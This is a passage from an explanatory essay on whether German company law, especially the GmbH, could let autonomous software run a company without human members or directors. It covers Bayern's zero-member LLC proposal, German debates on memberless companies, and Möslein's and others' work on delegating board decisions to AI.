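# Florian Möslein on whether German company law can house an autonomous system

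## The American proposal and the question it raised for German law, 2014 to 2016

Florian Möslein is a German scholar of private and company law. He has studied whether software can run a company with no human in control, and whether German law allows this.

The company form matters to software because software has no legal standing of its own. A program cannot own a house, and when it places an order, the law treats the program as a tool and the order as the act of whoever uses it. A company, however, is a legal person, meaning that it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Suppose a company's internal rules committed it to do whatever a certain program decided, and no human remained who could overrule the program. The program would still not be a legal person, but in practice it could do most of what a legal person can, without any parliament having to grant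 it that power.

Möslein was a professor at Marburg from 2013 to 2026, where he taught civil law and German and European business law. Since May 2026 he has been Professor of Innovation and Law in Vienna, according to the University of Vienna's *Möslein, Florian* page. He entered the subject with a joint paper, *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether company law in the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could provide legal "housing" for autonomous systems, its term for advanced software, artificial intelligence and other rule-driven systems that act without continuing human direction. Its six authors were Shawn Bayern of Florida State University, Thomas Burri and Daniel Häusermann of St. Gallen, Thomas Grant and Richard Williams of Cambridge, and Möslein. They state that they contributed equally and do not say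 who wrote which part, so Möslein's link to the German section is inferred from his field. The paper was already circulating in 2016, when Burri summarised it for an Oxford law blog in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*.

The authors wrote for readers "interested in, encouraged by, or alarmed at" the prospect, and declined to say which reaction was right. Their claim was about what existing statutes permit, and it could be correct even if the thing permitted is a terrible idea. Most of the German argument has to be read as the same kind of claim.

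### Software with money of its own

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the observation that bitcoin lets software handle money without a bank. Banks open accounts for people and companies and have to check who their customers are, so a program could previously handle money only on somebody's behalf. With bitcoin, it could take payment from strangers and spend the proceeds on whatever it needed to keep running. Bayern imagined software that one might class as a computer virus, except that it stored backup copies of customers' data for a fee and paid for its own disk space. He also imagined a network of vending machines whose software hires people to refill them.

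According to Bayern, some programmers would build a business they didn't own because they enjoyed the technical challenge, and customers might help fund it because a service without an owner doesn't need to make a profit. In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already described a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so ends up with no owner.

A program can pay its bills in Bitcoin, but Bitcoin does not give it a lease, a bank account or a lawyer who can file a suit in its name. A company form would supply these. It would also help those who deal with the program. If a program without a company breaks a supply contract, the supplier has no obvious defendant. A court might hold the designer liable for negligence, if the designer can be found, and Bayern was even willing to let plaintiffs sue the program itself. A company would give the supplier a defendant with a registered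 address and its own assets.

Bayern admitted that a selfish developer may have little reason to use a company, because a company shields its members from its debts but does not shield programmers from liability for their own wrongs. He suggested that future statutes might extend the shield to encourage developers to use companies.

In this debate, "legal person" has a narrow meaning, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, limits to the capacity to perform basic legal functions such as owning property, contracting and suing. The term implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth, and Bayern treats constitutional rights as a separate matter. Legal persons have never all had the same abilities. Corporations, for example, can merge with each other but cannot marry, while the opposite is true of human beings.

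### The five steps

Bayern's vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, a form that each US state creates by its own statute and that founders shape mainly through an operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's internal rules. The full recipe comes from Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, and the six authors took it over in their joint paper:

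1. A person files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member, as American law calls the holder of an interest in the company.
2. That person, possibly together with the company, enters into an operating agreement.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as the autonomous system determines, on whatever terms and conditions the founder thinks the system needs.
4. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the system runs on.
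5. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

Most of the theory is in the third step, which relies on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. Under this principle, a company's constitution can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. An agreement, like a program, is largely a list of conditions and their consequences, and the conditions need not be human decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a formula so complicated that only software works it out. The owners can enforce the result because their agreement provides for it, even though no human follows the details of the calculation. The third step extends this from one payment to everything the company does.

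The principle applies only if somebody can prove to a court what the system's output or state was, because otherwise the agreement has nothing to refer to. The system does not have to be intelligent, so a simple program that holds money in escrow until both sides have performed would qualify. Full independence requires a bit more, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses it by default, but the founder could retain a lawyer in advance to answer any claims.

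The third step already gives the software control, but any remaining member could amend the operating agreement and take that control back. The founder therefore withdraws, leaving what Bayern calls a zero-member LLC. Withdrawal also creates the legal risk, because the model statute that more than twenty states use as a basis dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a rule that the operating agreement may override, but American critics have disputed that any court would let the company continue.

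### An automated storage company

Bayern and colleagues give the example of a cloud-storage service that needs no futuristic technology. The service takes payment online through an automated interface, perhaps in cryptocurrency. It uses the money to reserve space with large providers such as Amazon or Oracle, and handles file retrieval without staff. Its contracts with customers describe only what the algorithms can and cannot do.

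Under the five steps, a programmer would form an LLC and write its operating agreement. Under that agreement, the company would enter a contract with a customer whenever the software confirmed a payment, and with a provider whenever the software reserved space. The programmer would then transfer any servers, the rights in the code and perhaps some opening funds to the company, and withdraw from it. A customer would still click the same button and get the same storage, but could sue the company if files disappeared. Amazon's contract would be with a legal person that owns whatever the service has earned. The proposal leaves aside who would want to set this up or profit from it.

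Their other example gives a partial answer. A wealthy founder wants a digital archive, like the Internet Archive, to last forever. The founder does not trust successive human trustees to stick to the mission, and so is attracted by having nobody left who can change the rules.

### What a GmbH is

The German counterpart of the LLC is the GmbH (*Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*), a private limited company with its own statute, the GmbHG of 1892. One or more persons may form a GmbH for any lawful purpose by signing articles, the company's founding contract, in notarial form, as the University of Würzburg's *Selected legal provisions on partnership and company law* sets out. The founders contribute at least €25,000 in share capital and have the company entered in the commercial register, according to Brandenburg's *Limited liability company (GmbH)*. From then on they are its members, or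 shareholders.

Limited liability means that creditors can claim payment only from the company. The GmbHG provides for this in *§ 13 Legal person; commercial company*. The same section gives the GmbH its own rights and obligations and lets it own land and appear in court. The company acts through a managing director (*Geschäftsführer*), who runs it and represents it to outsiders. According to the federal government's guide *Duties of the management of limited liability companies*, the managing director must show the diligence of a prudent businessperson and is personally liable to the company for damages if they breach that duty.

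Bayern and colleagues write that a GmbH's sole member must be a natural person (a human being). This looks like a slip, because the provision they quote refers only to "one person or several persons", and German companies commonly own GmbHs.

Whether Bayern's method works under another country's law depends on how much of the company statute the founders may change. Some rules are defaults, which apply only if the founders have not agreed otherwise. On Bayern's reading, the 90-day limit is a default, as are nearly all the rules of American LLC law. Other rules are mandatory. For instance, the articles of a GmbH cannot waive the notary requirement. Bayern and colleagues describe the GmbH as a flexible and enabling form, which is fair by European standards, but it has more mandatory rules than an LLC.

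Two of the five steps cause legal problems for a GmbH. A single founder can form the company, as German law has allowed since 1980, and can transfer servers and code to it. But the third step, which hands the company's decisions to software, conflicts with the rule that only a human being may be managing director. The fifth raises the long-disputed question of whether a GmbH can survive the loss of its last member.

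### Making the machine itself a person

The legislature could take a more direct route and declare the machine a person. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament proposed a special legal status for robots, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would count as electronic persons. The proposal responded to what lawyers call responsibility gaps, where a machine's own decision leads to harm or a disputed contract and the existing rules do not clearly assign the result to anyone.

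Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a Tübingen dissertation on legal status for AI in a book series that Möslein co-edits, starts from the position that AI systems are at present undoubtedly legal objects, meaning things that people have rights over. An electronic person would be the first purely mechanical thing to become a legal subject instead. Creating one would also take a good deal of legal design, and Hawighorst has to work through when such a person would begin and end, whether it needs a name and an entry in a register, who would represent it and which assets would be liable for its debts. Company law has long had rules on all of these points for the GmbH, which is a large part of the appeal of using an existing company form.

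In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Jan-Erik Schirmer, another German private lawyer, takes an intermediate position. Schirmer accepts that the responsibility gaps exist but fears a "humanization trap". On this view, Western legal systems treat personality primarily as a moral status and presume that whoever holds it has every right a person can have. Once a robot is a person, anyone who wants to deny it worker protection or constitutional rights must justify doing so. Schirmer instead proposes *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, partial legal capacity, which German law already applies to a company that is still being formed. Such a company can buy goods and hire staff as far as its formation requires, but can do nothing that presupposes registration. An entity with partial capacity starts with none, and each addition needs a reason. Because today's systems work as sophisticated servants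 acting for someone else, Schirmer would for now give them only the capacity a servant's function requires, for example in making contracts.

The company route avoids the moral question at the outset because nobody has to declare that a machine is a person. The company is the person, and a court need not examine what sort of mind, if any, directs it. On Schirmer's reasoning, however, the problem may only be postponed. A GmbH has full legal personality, and the German constitution extends fundamental rights to legal persons so far as the nature of each right allows, so somebody would then have to argue for taking rights away. Bayern and colleagues saw this difficulty and left it open. A court might grant a company run by software the same rights as any other company, refuse them all on the ground that companies have rights only because human beings act through them, or protect the company's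 property but deny it a voice in elections.

### Two German debates that had not met

German lawyers had been arguing for years about what a legal person is and whether a machine could be one. The first argument goes back to the nineteenth century, when Friedrich Carl von Savigny treated the legal person as an artificial creation of the law and Otto von Gierke thought associations were real entities with a will of their own. In 2006 the legal sociologist Gunter Teubner wrote about electronic agents as actors in law. By 2015 constitutional lawyers had also taken positions. Jens Kersten favoured the possibility of personality for machines, while Hans Peter Bull was strictly against it.

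Bayern and colleagues were surprised that, as far as they knew, no one had asked whether a GmbH could house an autonomous system under the existing statute. The closest work was a 2016 article by Schirmer, which took a company-law perspective but argued mainly about what the law ought to be. The gap is perhaps less surprising than they suggest. Writers on machine personality were asking whether the law should recognise a new kind of actor, and had no obvious reason to look for the answer in a commentary on the GmbHG. Company lawyers had treated the GmbH without members as a doctrinal puzzle with hardly any practical use, and had no reason to connect it with software until Bayern proposed a method that requires such a company.

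## Can a GmbH exist without members? The debate from 1915 and the 2017 argument

In 1915 Max Hachenburg, an early commentator on the GmbHG, published an essay on companies that buy their own shares. German company lawyers have argued ever since about what happens when a GmbH ends up holding all its own shares. They call such a company a *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or no-man company, a play on *Ein-Mann-GmbH*, the one-man company. The debate has lasted because whether such a company can exist depends on what a GmbH is.

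Nobody can found a GmbH without members, since § 1 GmbHG requires at least one person to form it. The 2017 argument therefore starts with an ordinary one-member company that later loses its member, as in Bayern's argument about the LLC.

### How a GmbH loses its last member

A founder who wants to leave on a chosen day can sell the only share to the company itself. § 33 GmbHG sets two conditions for this, which Timo Fest of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg explains in the lecture slides *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026).

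The first is that the founder has paid the full contribution for the share. Many founders have not, because they can register a GmbH with the minimum capital of €25,000 after paying only half. If the company bought a half-paid share, it would owe the missing €12,500 to itself. The debt would disappear, and creditors would lose an asset they could have relied on. Such a purchase is void, and the founder stays a member.

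The second condition limits the price the company may pay for the founder's share. Suppose the company has share capital of €25,000 and net assets (assets minus debts and provisions) of €40,000. The law reserves €25,000 to protect creditors, so the company may spend at most €15,000 on the share. If it paid €20,000, its net assets would fall to €20,000, which is €5,000 less than the share capital. The contract of sale would be void, but the transfer of the share would still be effective. The company would then have no member and a claim to get its €20,000 back in exchange for the share. A founder who gives the share away avoids this limit, and Bayern's founder, who wants only to withdraw, could do that.

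Section 33 does not require the company to leave any of its shares with another holder. By contrast, Kunstmann notes that a stock corporation's holding of its own shares may not exceed 10% of its capital.

Bayern and colleagues list three other ways a GmbH can lose its last member. The first is inheritance, when the sole member names the company as heir and dies. The second is forfeiture, when a member fails to pay a contribution. The company sets a final deadline of at least a month and declares the share forfeited if the member misses it. It can then try to recover the money from earlier owners or sell the share at auction, so it usually keeps the share only if both attempts fail. The third is redemption, which the articles have to permit. Redemption destroys the share, so the company cannot later sell it to a new member, as it could if it had bought the share.

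### Void, permanent or temporary

Several German writers between 1938 and 1972 held that a memberless GmbH is legally impossible and that any act leading to one must be void. On this view, the sale of the last share to the company fails and the founder remains a member, even unwillingly. Bayern and colleagues answer that such acts can have legitimate reasons and that the law itself sometimes brings them about, as in the inheritance case. Inheritance is difficult for the strict view because a dead member cannot keep the share, so if the transfer is not recognised, someone else would have to take it.

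Hachenburg, by contrast, thought the shell of a corporation could survive the loss of its members indefinitely. Peter Kreutz defended the same conclusion in 1985, and Arnd Bretschneider took it up in a 1994 monograph, but it has remained a minority view.

Most German scholars hold that a GmbH can exist without members, but only for a transitional period before its dissolution. In German law, dissolution begins the winding-up. The company remains a legal person while its liquidators, normally the managing directors, collect what it is owed, pay its debts and deal with what is left.

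Supporters of this view disagree about how dissolution starts. Karsten Schmidt and others believe that it starts automatically when the company loses its last member, and that the company can continue only if somebody passes a resolution to continue it. Others, including Christine Windbichler, think there is only a duty to start dissolution by appointing a temporary managing director. The arguments for an automatic start are that it fixes the date on which dissolution begins and spares the courts from deciding how long a company may go without members.

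The statute does not settle the matter. The grounds for dissolution listed in § 60 GmbHG include the end of a fixed term, a members' resolution, a court judgment and insolvency, but not the loss of all members (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, *Limited Liability Companies Act*, official English translation). This omission slightly supports Hachenburg's side, but it is weak evidence because the legislature may not have thought about the case.

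This disagreement affects whether an autonomous system could keep operating. Suppose the founder of the automated storage company in the American proposal has just transferred the last share to the company itself. If dissolution is automatic, the company is in liquidation from that day. Its liquidators may take on new business only to complete what is already pending, so the service would have to stop accepting new customers. If there is only a duty to start dissolution, the company can carry on trading until somebody acts on that duty. It has no members to complain, and customers and suppliers who get what they are owed have little reason to. A well-run system could therefore continue undisturbed for years, which supporters of this view certainly did not intend.

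### The objections and the reply from machine decisions

Bayern and colleagues report three main objections to letting a GmbH exist permanently without members. The first is that a GmbH is a membership company, so it needs members. The second is that founders could use a permanently memberless GmbH to evade the law of foundations. The third is that it would have no functioning decision-making body, which an organisation arguably needs to be a legal person.

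The 2017 argument responds to what its proponents regard as the core objection, that a GmbH without members has no decision-making body. Autonomous systems can make decisions without a governing group of humans. Simple algorithms do so by applying a finite set of if-then rules, and artificial intelligence can also learn. The system would make the company's decisions and use the company's legal personality, since it has none of its own.

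This is neat, but it does not answer the objection about membership. If a GmbH is by definition an association of members, putting capable software inside one does not give it a member. Bayern and colleagues suggest a better answer in passing, which is that the objection is somewhat circular because it assumes the definition it is supposed to prove. German law has also given up a similar definition before. Critics of the one-member GmbH objected that companies rest on contracts, and one person cannot make a contract alone. The one-member company is now widely accepted, but the legislature expressly allowed people to form one in 1980 and has never done the same for a company with no members.

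Software makes the foundation objection stronger. A foundation is a fund that a founder commits to a purpose, and it has no members by design. In Germany it needs state recognition and is subject to public supervision. A founder who could create much the same thing by giving a GmbH its last share would avoid both. Few founders would have wanted a memberless GmbH for this purpose as long as it was bound to stop functioning, but one that software can run for decades is a much more serious alternative to a foundation. Bayern and colleagues even call their example of the everlasting digital archive a "perpetual autonomous foundation".

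### Who would exercise the members' powers?

The reply also has a problem on its own terms. A GmbH makes decisions at two levels, management and the members' meeting, and the software is mostly useful for management. In the storage example, it accepts customers and reserves disk space. A memberless GmbH could always make such decisions because it still has its managing director. It lacks the members' meeting, where the software is less useful.

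Under § 46 GmbHG, the members approve the annual accounts and decide how to use the profit. They appoint, supervise and dismiss the managing directors, and decide whether the company should claim damages from them. Under § 53, they alone can amend the articles.

The company cannot fill the gap by voting with the share it has acquired. According to FAU, a GmbH has neither votes nor profit rights from its own shares while it holds them. The GmbHG has no express rule on this, so lawyers apply the rule for stock corporations by analogy. The rule prevents managers from using the company's shares to increase their own power over the members. Software that decides for the company therefore cannot vote with those shares either.

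Bayern and colleagues treat the equivalent Swiss rule as a main reason why a Swiss corporation must not own all its own shares, because nobody could then vote at the annual meeting. They do not discuss the point in their German section, and it is hard to see why it should matter less there.

Careful drafting could help with some of this, because the powers in § 46 apply only where the articles do not provide otherwise. Before leaving, the founder could give an advisory board the power to appoint managing directors. The founder could also write a rule into the articles under which the software picks the candidate, but no German court has approved such a rule, and the candidate would still have to be a natural person.

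Amending the articles, however, requires a members' resolution under § 53, passed by three quarters of the votes cast and recorded by a notary. The articles may add requirements, but § 53 does not allow them to give the decision to someone else. Since the articles fix the company's name, seat, purpose and share capital, a memberless storage company might have no lawful way to change its stated purpose and move into another line of business.

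Other provisions also assume that there are members somewhere in the background:

- If a GmbH has no managing director, § 35 lets outsiders serve documents on its members. A memberless GmbH whose managing director resigns or dies has nobody to receive a lawsuit until a court steps in. That removes one of the main advantages a company was supposed to offer the people who deal with the software.
- Under § 61, a court can dissolve a company whose purpose has become impossible, but only members holding at least a tenth of the capital can bring the action.
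- § 62 allows an authority to dissolve a company that endangers the public good, but the trigger is that the members pass unlawful resolutions or knowingly let the managing directors break the law. On its wording, it does not fit a company that has no members.

The last two points help to explain why most scholars insist on dissolution. A permanently memberless GmbH would escape some of the statute's ways of ending a company that has gone wrong. Creditors can still force an insolvent company into insolvency proceedings, as a defender of Hachenburg's view could reply, but that offers no protection against a solvent company that does harm.

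### A company as the only member

Other sections of the GmbHG confirm that Bayern and colleagues were wrong to require a natural person as sole member. Where the legislature meant human beings, it said so, as in § 6, which allows only a "natural person" to be managing director. § 40 even specifies what the list of members must include when a member is a company.

The mistake matters because, if a company can be the sole member, a founder who wants no human members has an easier option than a memberless GmbH.

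GmbH A could belong to GmbH B, which belongs to GmbH C, and so on. However long the chain, it must end with an owner that nobody owns, but that owner need not be human. It could be a foundation or an American zero-member LLC. With an LLC, the German company would have a member with full voting rights, and the LLC's operating agreement would treat the software's output as the LLC's vote. An agent would have to appear before the notary to change the articles, as is routine for any foreign parent company. The GmbH would meet the membership objection and have a working members' meeting. The only remaining doubt would be whether the LLC can survive without members, which is itself disputed.

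The other possibility is a circle in which two companies own each other. The founder forms GmbH A, A forms GmbH B, and the founder then transfers the share in A to B. Each company is now the other's only member, and neither has a human member. Each company's managing director votes at the other's members' meeting, so the two managers could keep each other in office indefinitely.

The circle looks unlikely to work. The law suspends votes from a company's own shares so that managers do not control the body that supervises them, and in the circle they do control it. Bayern and colleagues report that Swiss law applies the same reasoning to a subsidiary that owns all of its parent as to a company that owns all of itself. If a German court did likewise, neither company could vote, and the founder would have the same problem as with a single company that owns itself. The chain is more promising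 because the member at the top is a separate entity, so there is no reason to suspend its votes.

### The paper's own doubts

Bayern and colleagues were uneasy about relying on the transitional period. The rules for companies that have lost their human participants are meant to let somebody wind up the business in an orderly way or pass it to new owners, and to protect creditors in the meantime. Using them to house an autonomous system would indefinitely prolong a situation that lawmakers intended to be temporary. Bayern and colleagues asked how far such an entity could make new contracts, how well its old ones would hold up and whether there should be a time limit. They also asked whether a change as large as legal personality for artificial intelligence should rest on rules written for a very different purpose.

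They observe that temporary legal arrangements have more than once become permanent. As a prediction this may be right, but it doesn't help a founder who needs to know now whether the company will soon be in liquidation.

They also worry that nobody could change the company once the founder has gone. A purpose that makes sense at first may become useless or harmful, and they point to blockchain-based organisations that had the same problem when their built-in commands proved unwise. Somebody must then have the power to intervene, which contradicts the idea of an organisation that runs itself. They expect an artificial intelligence in this position to hire human help. The programmer who adapts it could become the only person with real influence over the company, but company law gives programmers no formal role and regulates them little or not at all.

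German law makes this problem worse than their general discussion suggests, because § 53 lets only the members amend the articles. A programmer can rewrite the software but cannot change the articles. If the company acquired its last share by purchase, gift or inheritance, it can sell that share, and the suspended rights revive for the buyer. The buyer can then make the necessary amendments, but can also dismiss the managing director, switch off the software and keep the assets, so the system is no longer independent. A GmbH that has redeemed its last share cannot do this, because it has no share left to sell.

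The paper gives two different answers for Germany. Its German section concludes that existing law offers a possibility for an autonomous system to exercise "some or all the elements of legal personhood" through a memberless GmbH. According to the paper's overall conclusion, German scholarship is generally sceptical of such a company. Housing a system in a GmbH is not categorically excluded, it adds, but "a human member must be there to chaperone it".

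The two statements are compatible only if the possibility is modest. A memberless GmbH can probably exist for a while, and on a minority view it can exist permanently. Someone advising a founder would have to follow the prevailing view, and therefore the more cautious conclusion. That conclusion still needs one correction, because the chaperone has to be a member but does not have to be human.

### Linardatos and the case for a new statute

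*Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (Linardatos, 2021), a postdoctoral thesis accepted at Mannheim, is the most extensive later German treatment and takes a different approach. Linardatos discusses memberless software organisations and asks what an artificial legal person would need to exist without a time limit. He examines separately whether it needs human members behind it and whether it needs human management.

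Linardatos opens with a fable that a jurist named Schwarz published in 1908. Five philosophers wake after a hundred years and see an electric tram. They know that horses pull carriages, so they look for the horse. One imagines a fictitious horse, and another declares that the tram company itself is a living creature with a head, hands and feet. A schoolboy tells them that force moves every carriage, and that a horse is only one source of it. Linardatos uses the story to warn lawyers against squeezing new technology into familiar patterns. It also works well as a reply to the claim that a company must have members because companies always have had them, but it doesn't address the worry about foundations, which is about public control.

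Linardatos addresses public control through legislation by proposing a new kind of legal subject, which would be created through state permission combined with fixed statutory conditions. It would have to be identifiable and have a stated purpose, and it would act through representatives and administrators. Its own capital or insurance would have to cover the harm it causes. He also drafts the statutory text, including rules on how such a subject comes to an end.

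A statute of this kind would remove the need to extend the transitional period of a GmbH or find someone to cast the members' votes. The state would examine the system before it became a legal person, much as it does with a foundation. But the German parliament would have to pass it, which using a GmbH was meant to avoid.

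## Must a human direct the company? Möslein's work on directors from 2017 to 2025

Even if a German court accepted the minority view that a GmbH can last without members, the founder of the automated storage company would still need a human to run it. Under § 6(2) GmbHG, only a natural person with full legal capacity can be a managing director, and the articles cannot provide otherwise.

The Stock Corporation Act (AktG) has the same requirement for the management board. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom*, a 2017 working paper that became a handbook chapter in 2018, mistakenly places it in § 93(3) AktG, a section on the duties and liability of board members. The requirement is in § 76(3), as Ponßen shows in *Der Menschenvorbehalt* (2024), a Berlin dissertation on the natural-person requirement.

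Software can still do most of the company's work, such as accepting orders. But the managing director can overrule it or switch it off, so the third step of Bayern's method fails in a GmbH, whatever happens to the members.

### A rule aimed at companies

The lawmakers who wrote the requirement wanted to keep other companies off the board. Ponßen traces the wording to a Weimar draft of 1931, which followed a decision by the Berlin appeal court in autumn 1930. The wording therefore predates the Nazi government, which enacted it in 1937 while trying to bring its leadership principle into company law.

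The 1937 Act barred legal persons from the management board. The 1965 Act instead required members to be natural persons, and the GmbHG followed in 1980. The new wording was not meant to change the law in 1965, but it also excludes software. For the administrative board of a European company, the statute still excludes only legal persons. It does not mention machines, which Ponßen takes to be an accident.

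Each time, the legislature presented the rule as a mere clarification. In 1965 it reasoned that the nature of the office requires a person to act personally, which more or less repeats the rule. Ponßen points out that German law lets a company be the liquidator of a stock corporation, and a liquidator takes over the board's whole position. In the GmbH & Co. KG, a common form of partnership, a GmbH runs the business. Companies can therefore manage other companies, and the legislature has chosen to bar them from certain boards.

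The Federal Court of Justice later described § 76(3) as a criterion for the supervisory board when it selects managers. One scholar had explained that the supervisory board should choose them for their personality. This makes some sense in a stock corporation, but in a GmbH the members normally appoint the managing director. Ponßen concludes that the purposes courts and scholars have identified so far give little reason to exclude a capable machine.

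### The constitutional decision of 2016

If the requirement is a policy choice, a company it excludes can challenge that choice under the constitution. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, decided a similar challenge on 12 January 2016. It concerned § 56(1) of the Insolvency Act, which allows only a natural person to be an insolvency administrator, the person who takes charge of a bankrupt debtor's assets. A limited liability company that wanted to do this work argued that the rule violated its freedom of occupation and its right to equal treatment. The court held that the rule violated neither.

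Möslein cites the decision and says it is hard to predict whether the court will one day require Germany to admit companies as directors. The decision makes that less likely but doesn't settle it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht emphasised that insolvency proceedings help creditors enforce justified claims and so fall under the constitutional guarantee of effective legal protection. The managing director of a storage company has no such role in the justice system, so a company that wanted the post could argue that the state has less reason to exclude it.

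Even a successful complaint would not let software serve as a director, because the rights at issue belong to legal persons and software is not one. Software would first need a company of its own. If that company were a GmbH, it would need a human managing director, so a human would still be required. The change would help only if the company serving as director had no human managers, as in Bayern's proposal for the LLC. Möslein sees this possibility in places such as Liechtenstein, which lets legal entities sit on boards. An autonomous system housed in a company could then become a director in the full legal sense.

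### Vital and the line between support and replacement

In 2014 newspapers reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, had appointed an algorithm to its board. The algorithm, Vital (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences), searched company data for trends that human analysts might miss. According to the reports, it would vote on investments like any other director. It helped approve two investments, one in a company that uses computers to discover anti-ageing drugs and one in a company that rates cancer therapies.

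Möslein explains that Vital was not a director under Hong Kong law. Legally, it was a tool whose output the board had agreed to look at. The human directors treated it as a board member with observer status, and someone at the firm admitted that it was not yet what one would call AI.

Möslein uses the case to distinguish AI that supports human directors, who may let it take certain decisions, from AI that replaces them, which he calls a robo-director. German law already permits AI support within limits but forbids replacing the directors. He expects AI to matter most on the board because directors make the most complex decisions in a company, choosing among many options, while shareholders mostly choose between two, such as voting yes or no.

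### What a director may hand over

When Möslein wrote, no statute or court had dealt with delegation to AI, so he reasoned by analogy from delegation to people. Directors cannot do everything themselves, and company laws let them delegate tasks to others. The British model articles, for instance, allow delegation "to such person or committee" as the directors think fit. A machine is neither a person nor a committee, but the provision is meant to let directors organise management efficiently, and Möslein thinks this purpose can justify including machines.

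Under the analogy, the limits on delegation apply too. As a New Zealand judge put it in 1995, a director can delegate particular powers but not the management function itself. Most legal systems leave the boundary vague, but Swiss law requires the board itself to choose the company's strategic goals, choose the means of reaching them and monitor whether the company is doing so. At the storage company, software could set daily prices and reserve disk space, while a human decided whether to enter a new market.

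Directors must also supervise whatever they delegate. According to Möslein, they must choose the system and its tasks carefully and understand the guidelines it follows, though not every line of code. He first suggests that humans should double-check any decision the system makes, which would defeat the purpose of automating a service that handles thousands of requests an hour. He also draws a more workable standard from the German rules on algorithmic trading, which require securities firms to keep their systems resilient, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. A director would similarly have to ensure that the system is stable, obeys the law and makes no fundamental management errors. In the Hamburg dissertation *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Aktiengesellschaft*, Windorf (2025) rejects applying the trading rules by analogy and develops separate duties for AI, which cover the choice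 of system, its training data, its resilience and later checks on its decisions.

Lieder (2022), in *From Corporate Governance to Algorithm Governance*, is stricter on the point that matters most for an autonomous company. Lieder argues that the management board of a stock corporation may delegate decisions to AI but may not commit itself in advance to accept whatever the AI decides. Whoever is responsible must always be able to switch the AI off. Lieder derives this from § 91(2) AktG, which obliges the board to detect early any development that could threaten the company's survival. Bayern's operating agreement makes the kind of advance commitment that Lieder rules out.

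In return, Lieder would not hold directors liable for an individual error if the algorithm works reliably and decides lawfully, and if the directors have no conflict of interest and oversee and document how it works.

### When a director may have to use AI

Möslein asks whether the law will continue to allow directors who distrust AI to avoid it altogether. The argument starts from the business judgment rule in § 93(1) AktG, under which board members do not breach their duty if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and for the company's benefit. If AI uses large amounts of data to make better predictions than people can, a decision made without it may one day count as badly informed.

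In 2017 Möslein thought it hard to establish that directors had a duty to use AI. The systems were expensive, companies had to do a lot of work to adapt them, and their predictions were not always better than human ones. Directors also need only adequate information, and courts mostly let them judge how much is worth paying for. But he expected the duty to emerge as AI became normal in boardrooms. Lieder agrees that the duty exists only in exceptional cases and says it depends on industry practice, the amount of data and the complexity of the decision. The cost argument is now much weaker, because a company can rent a capable general-purpose model cheaply and use it with little preparation.

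Together, the duty to use AI and the ban on delegating core decisions could eventually require directors to obtain the software's recommendation and justify any departure from it, while still making the decision personally. Directors would still be human, but they would have less and less to decide.

Möslein's emphasis moved towards delegation. In his 2020 webinar slides, *Robots in the Boardroom*, he wrote that the legal question was less whether robots can replace directors than whether directors can, or must, delegate to them. He also expected non-binding ethical guidelines on AI to gain legal force by helping to define directors' duties of care and loyalty. For example, a guideline on explainable AI might affect what shareholders can ask the board to disclose. Windorf disagrees, accepting such guidelines as orientation but not as the standard by which a supervisory board judges managers.

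### Why robo-directors would need different rules

Möslein argues that if a legislature admitted software to the board, much of company law would stop working, because it relies on incentives that affect people. Human directors are careful partly because they may have to pay damages, but a program has no savings to lose. Nor would a bonus for good results motivate it, since it has no use for money. On the other hand, a robo-director would have no personal reason to divert the company's assets, so the rules on conflicts of interest would matter less.

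Programmers could give a robo-director an aversion to loss, but then its behaviour would depend on their choices instead of the law's incentives. Möslein therefore expects control to shift from after a decision to before the appointment. Courts now decide whether a director breached a duty in a particular case. For a robo-director, the law might require someone to confirm beforehand that the code will follow the rules. Shareholders, supervisory boards and company-law courts lack the technical knowledge to do this. A state agency might have it, but Möslein worries that letting an agency approve the software that runs private firms would endanger entrepreneurial freedom.

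This proposal relies on his claim that a "straightforward analysis" of a robo-director's code makes its compliance easy to foresee. The claim is plausible for simple programs. An expert can, for instance, read an escrow program's condition for releasing the money and see what will happen.

It does not hold for a model that has learned its behaviour from data. The code of such a model mainly describes how to carry out a calculation, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. The code contains no line that blocks paying out the share capital, so an inspector cannot check for that rule by reading it. The inspector can test the model on many cases, but these are only a sample of the situations it will face in business. Its behaviour may also change when customers behave differently from the people in its training data, or when the supplier replaces the model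 with a newer version.

German writers on AI in companies have largely drawn this conclusion. Lieder asks for test runs before a company uses a system and continuous monitoring afterwards. Windorf treats training data as a decisive factor and adds later checks of whether the system's decisions were useful and lawful. Neither relies on prior checks alone. This is a problem for a company without humans, because monitoring needs someone to stay involved after an inspector has approved the software.

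Möslein's revised chapter, *Robots in the boardroom* (2025), keeps the prediction that controlling algorithms will gain importance over reviewing directors' conduct afterwards. Its main addition is a discussion of the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes strict requirements on companies that use AI, and boards have to build these into their oversight. But it takes a market-driven approach and contains no specific rules on the use of AI in board decisions. A storage company might therefore have to meet the Act's requirements for a particular system, but company law would still determine whether that system may run the company. Möslein's position on that question is much the same as in 2017. He holds that directors may delegate decisions to AI as long as they keep ultimate oversight.

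### Ponßen's defence and its exceptions

Möslein's point about incentives is also a better reason for the natural-person requirement than any the legislature gave. A GmbH with software as managing director would have no decision-maker with anything personal at stake, and because its members have limited liability, its creditors would carry most of the risk. A memberless GmbH would not even have an investor who could lose money.

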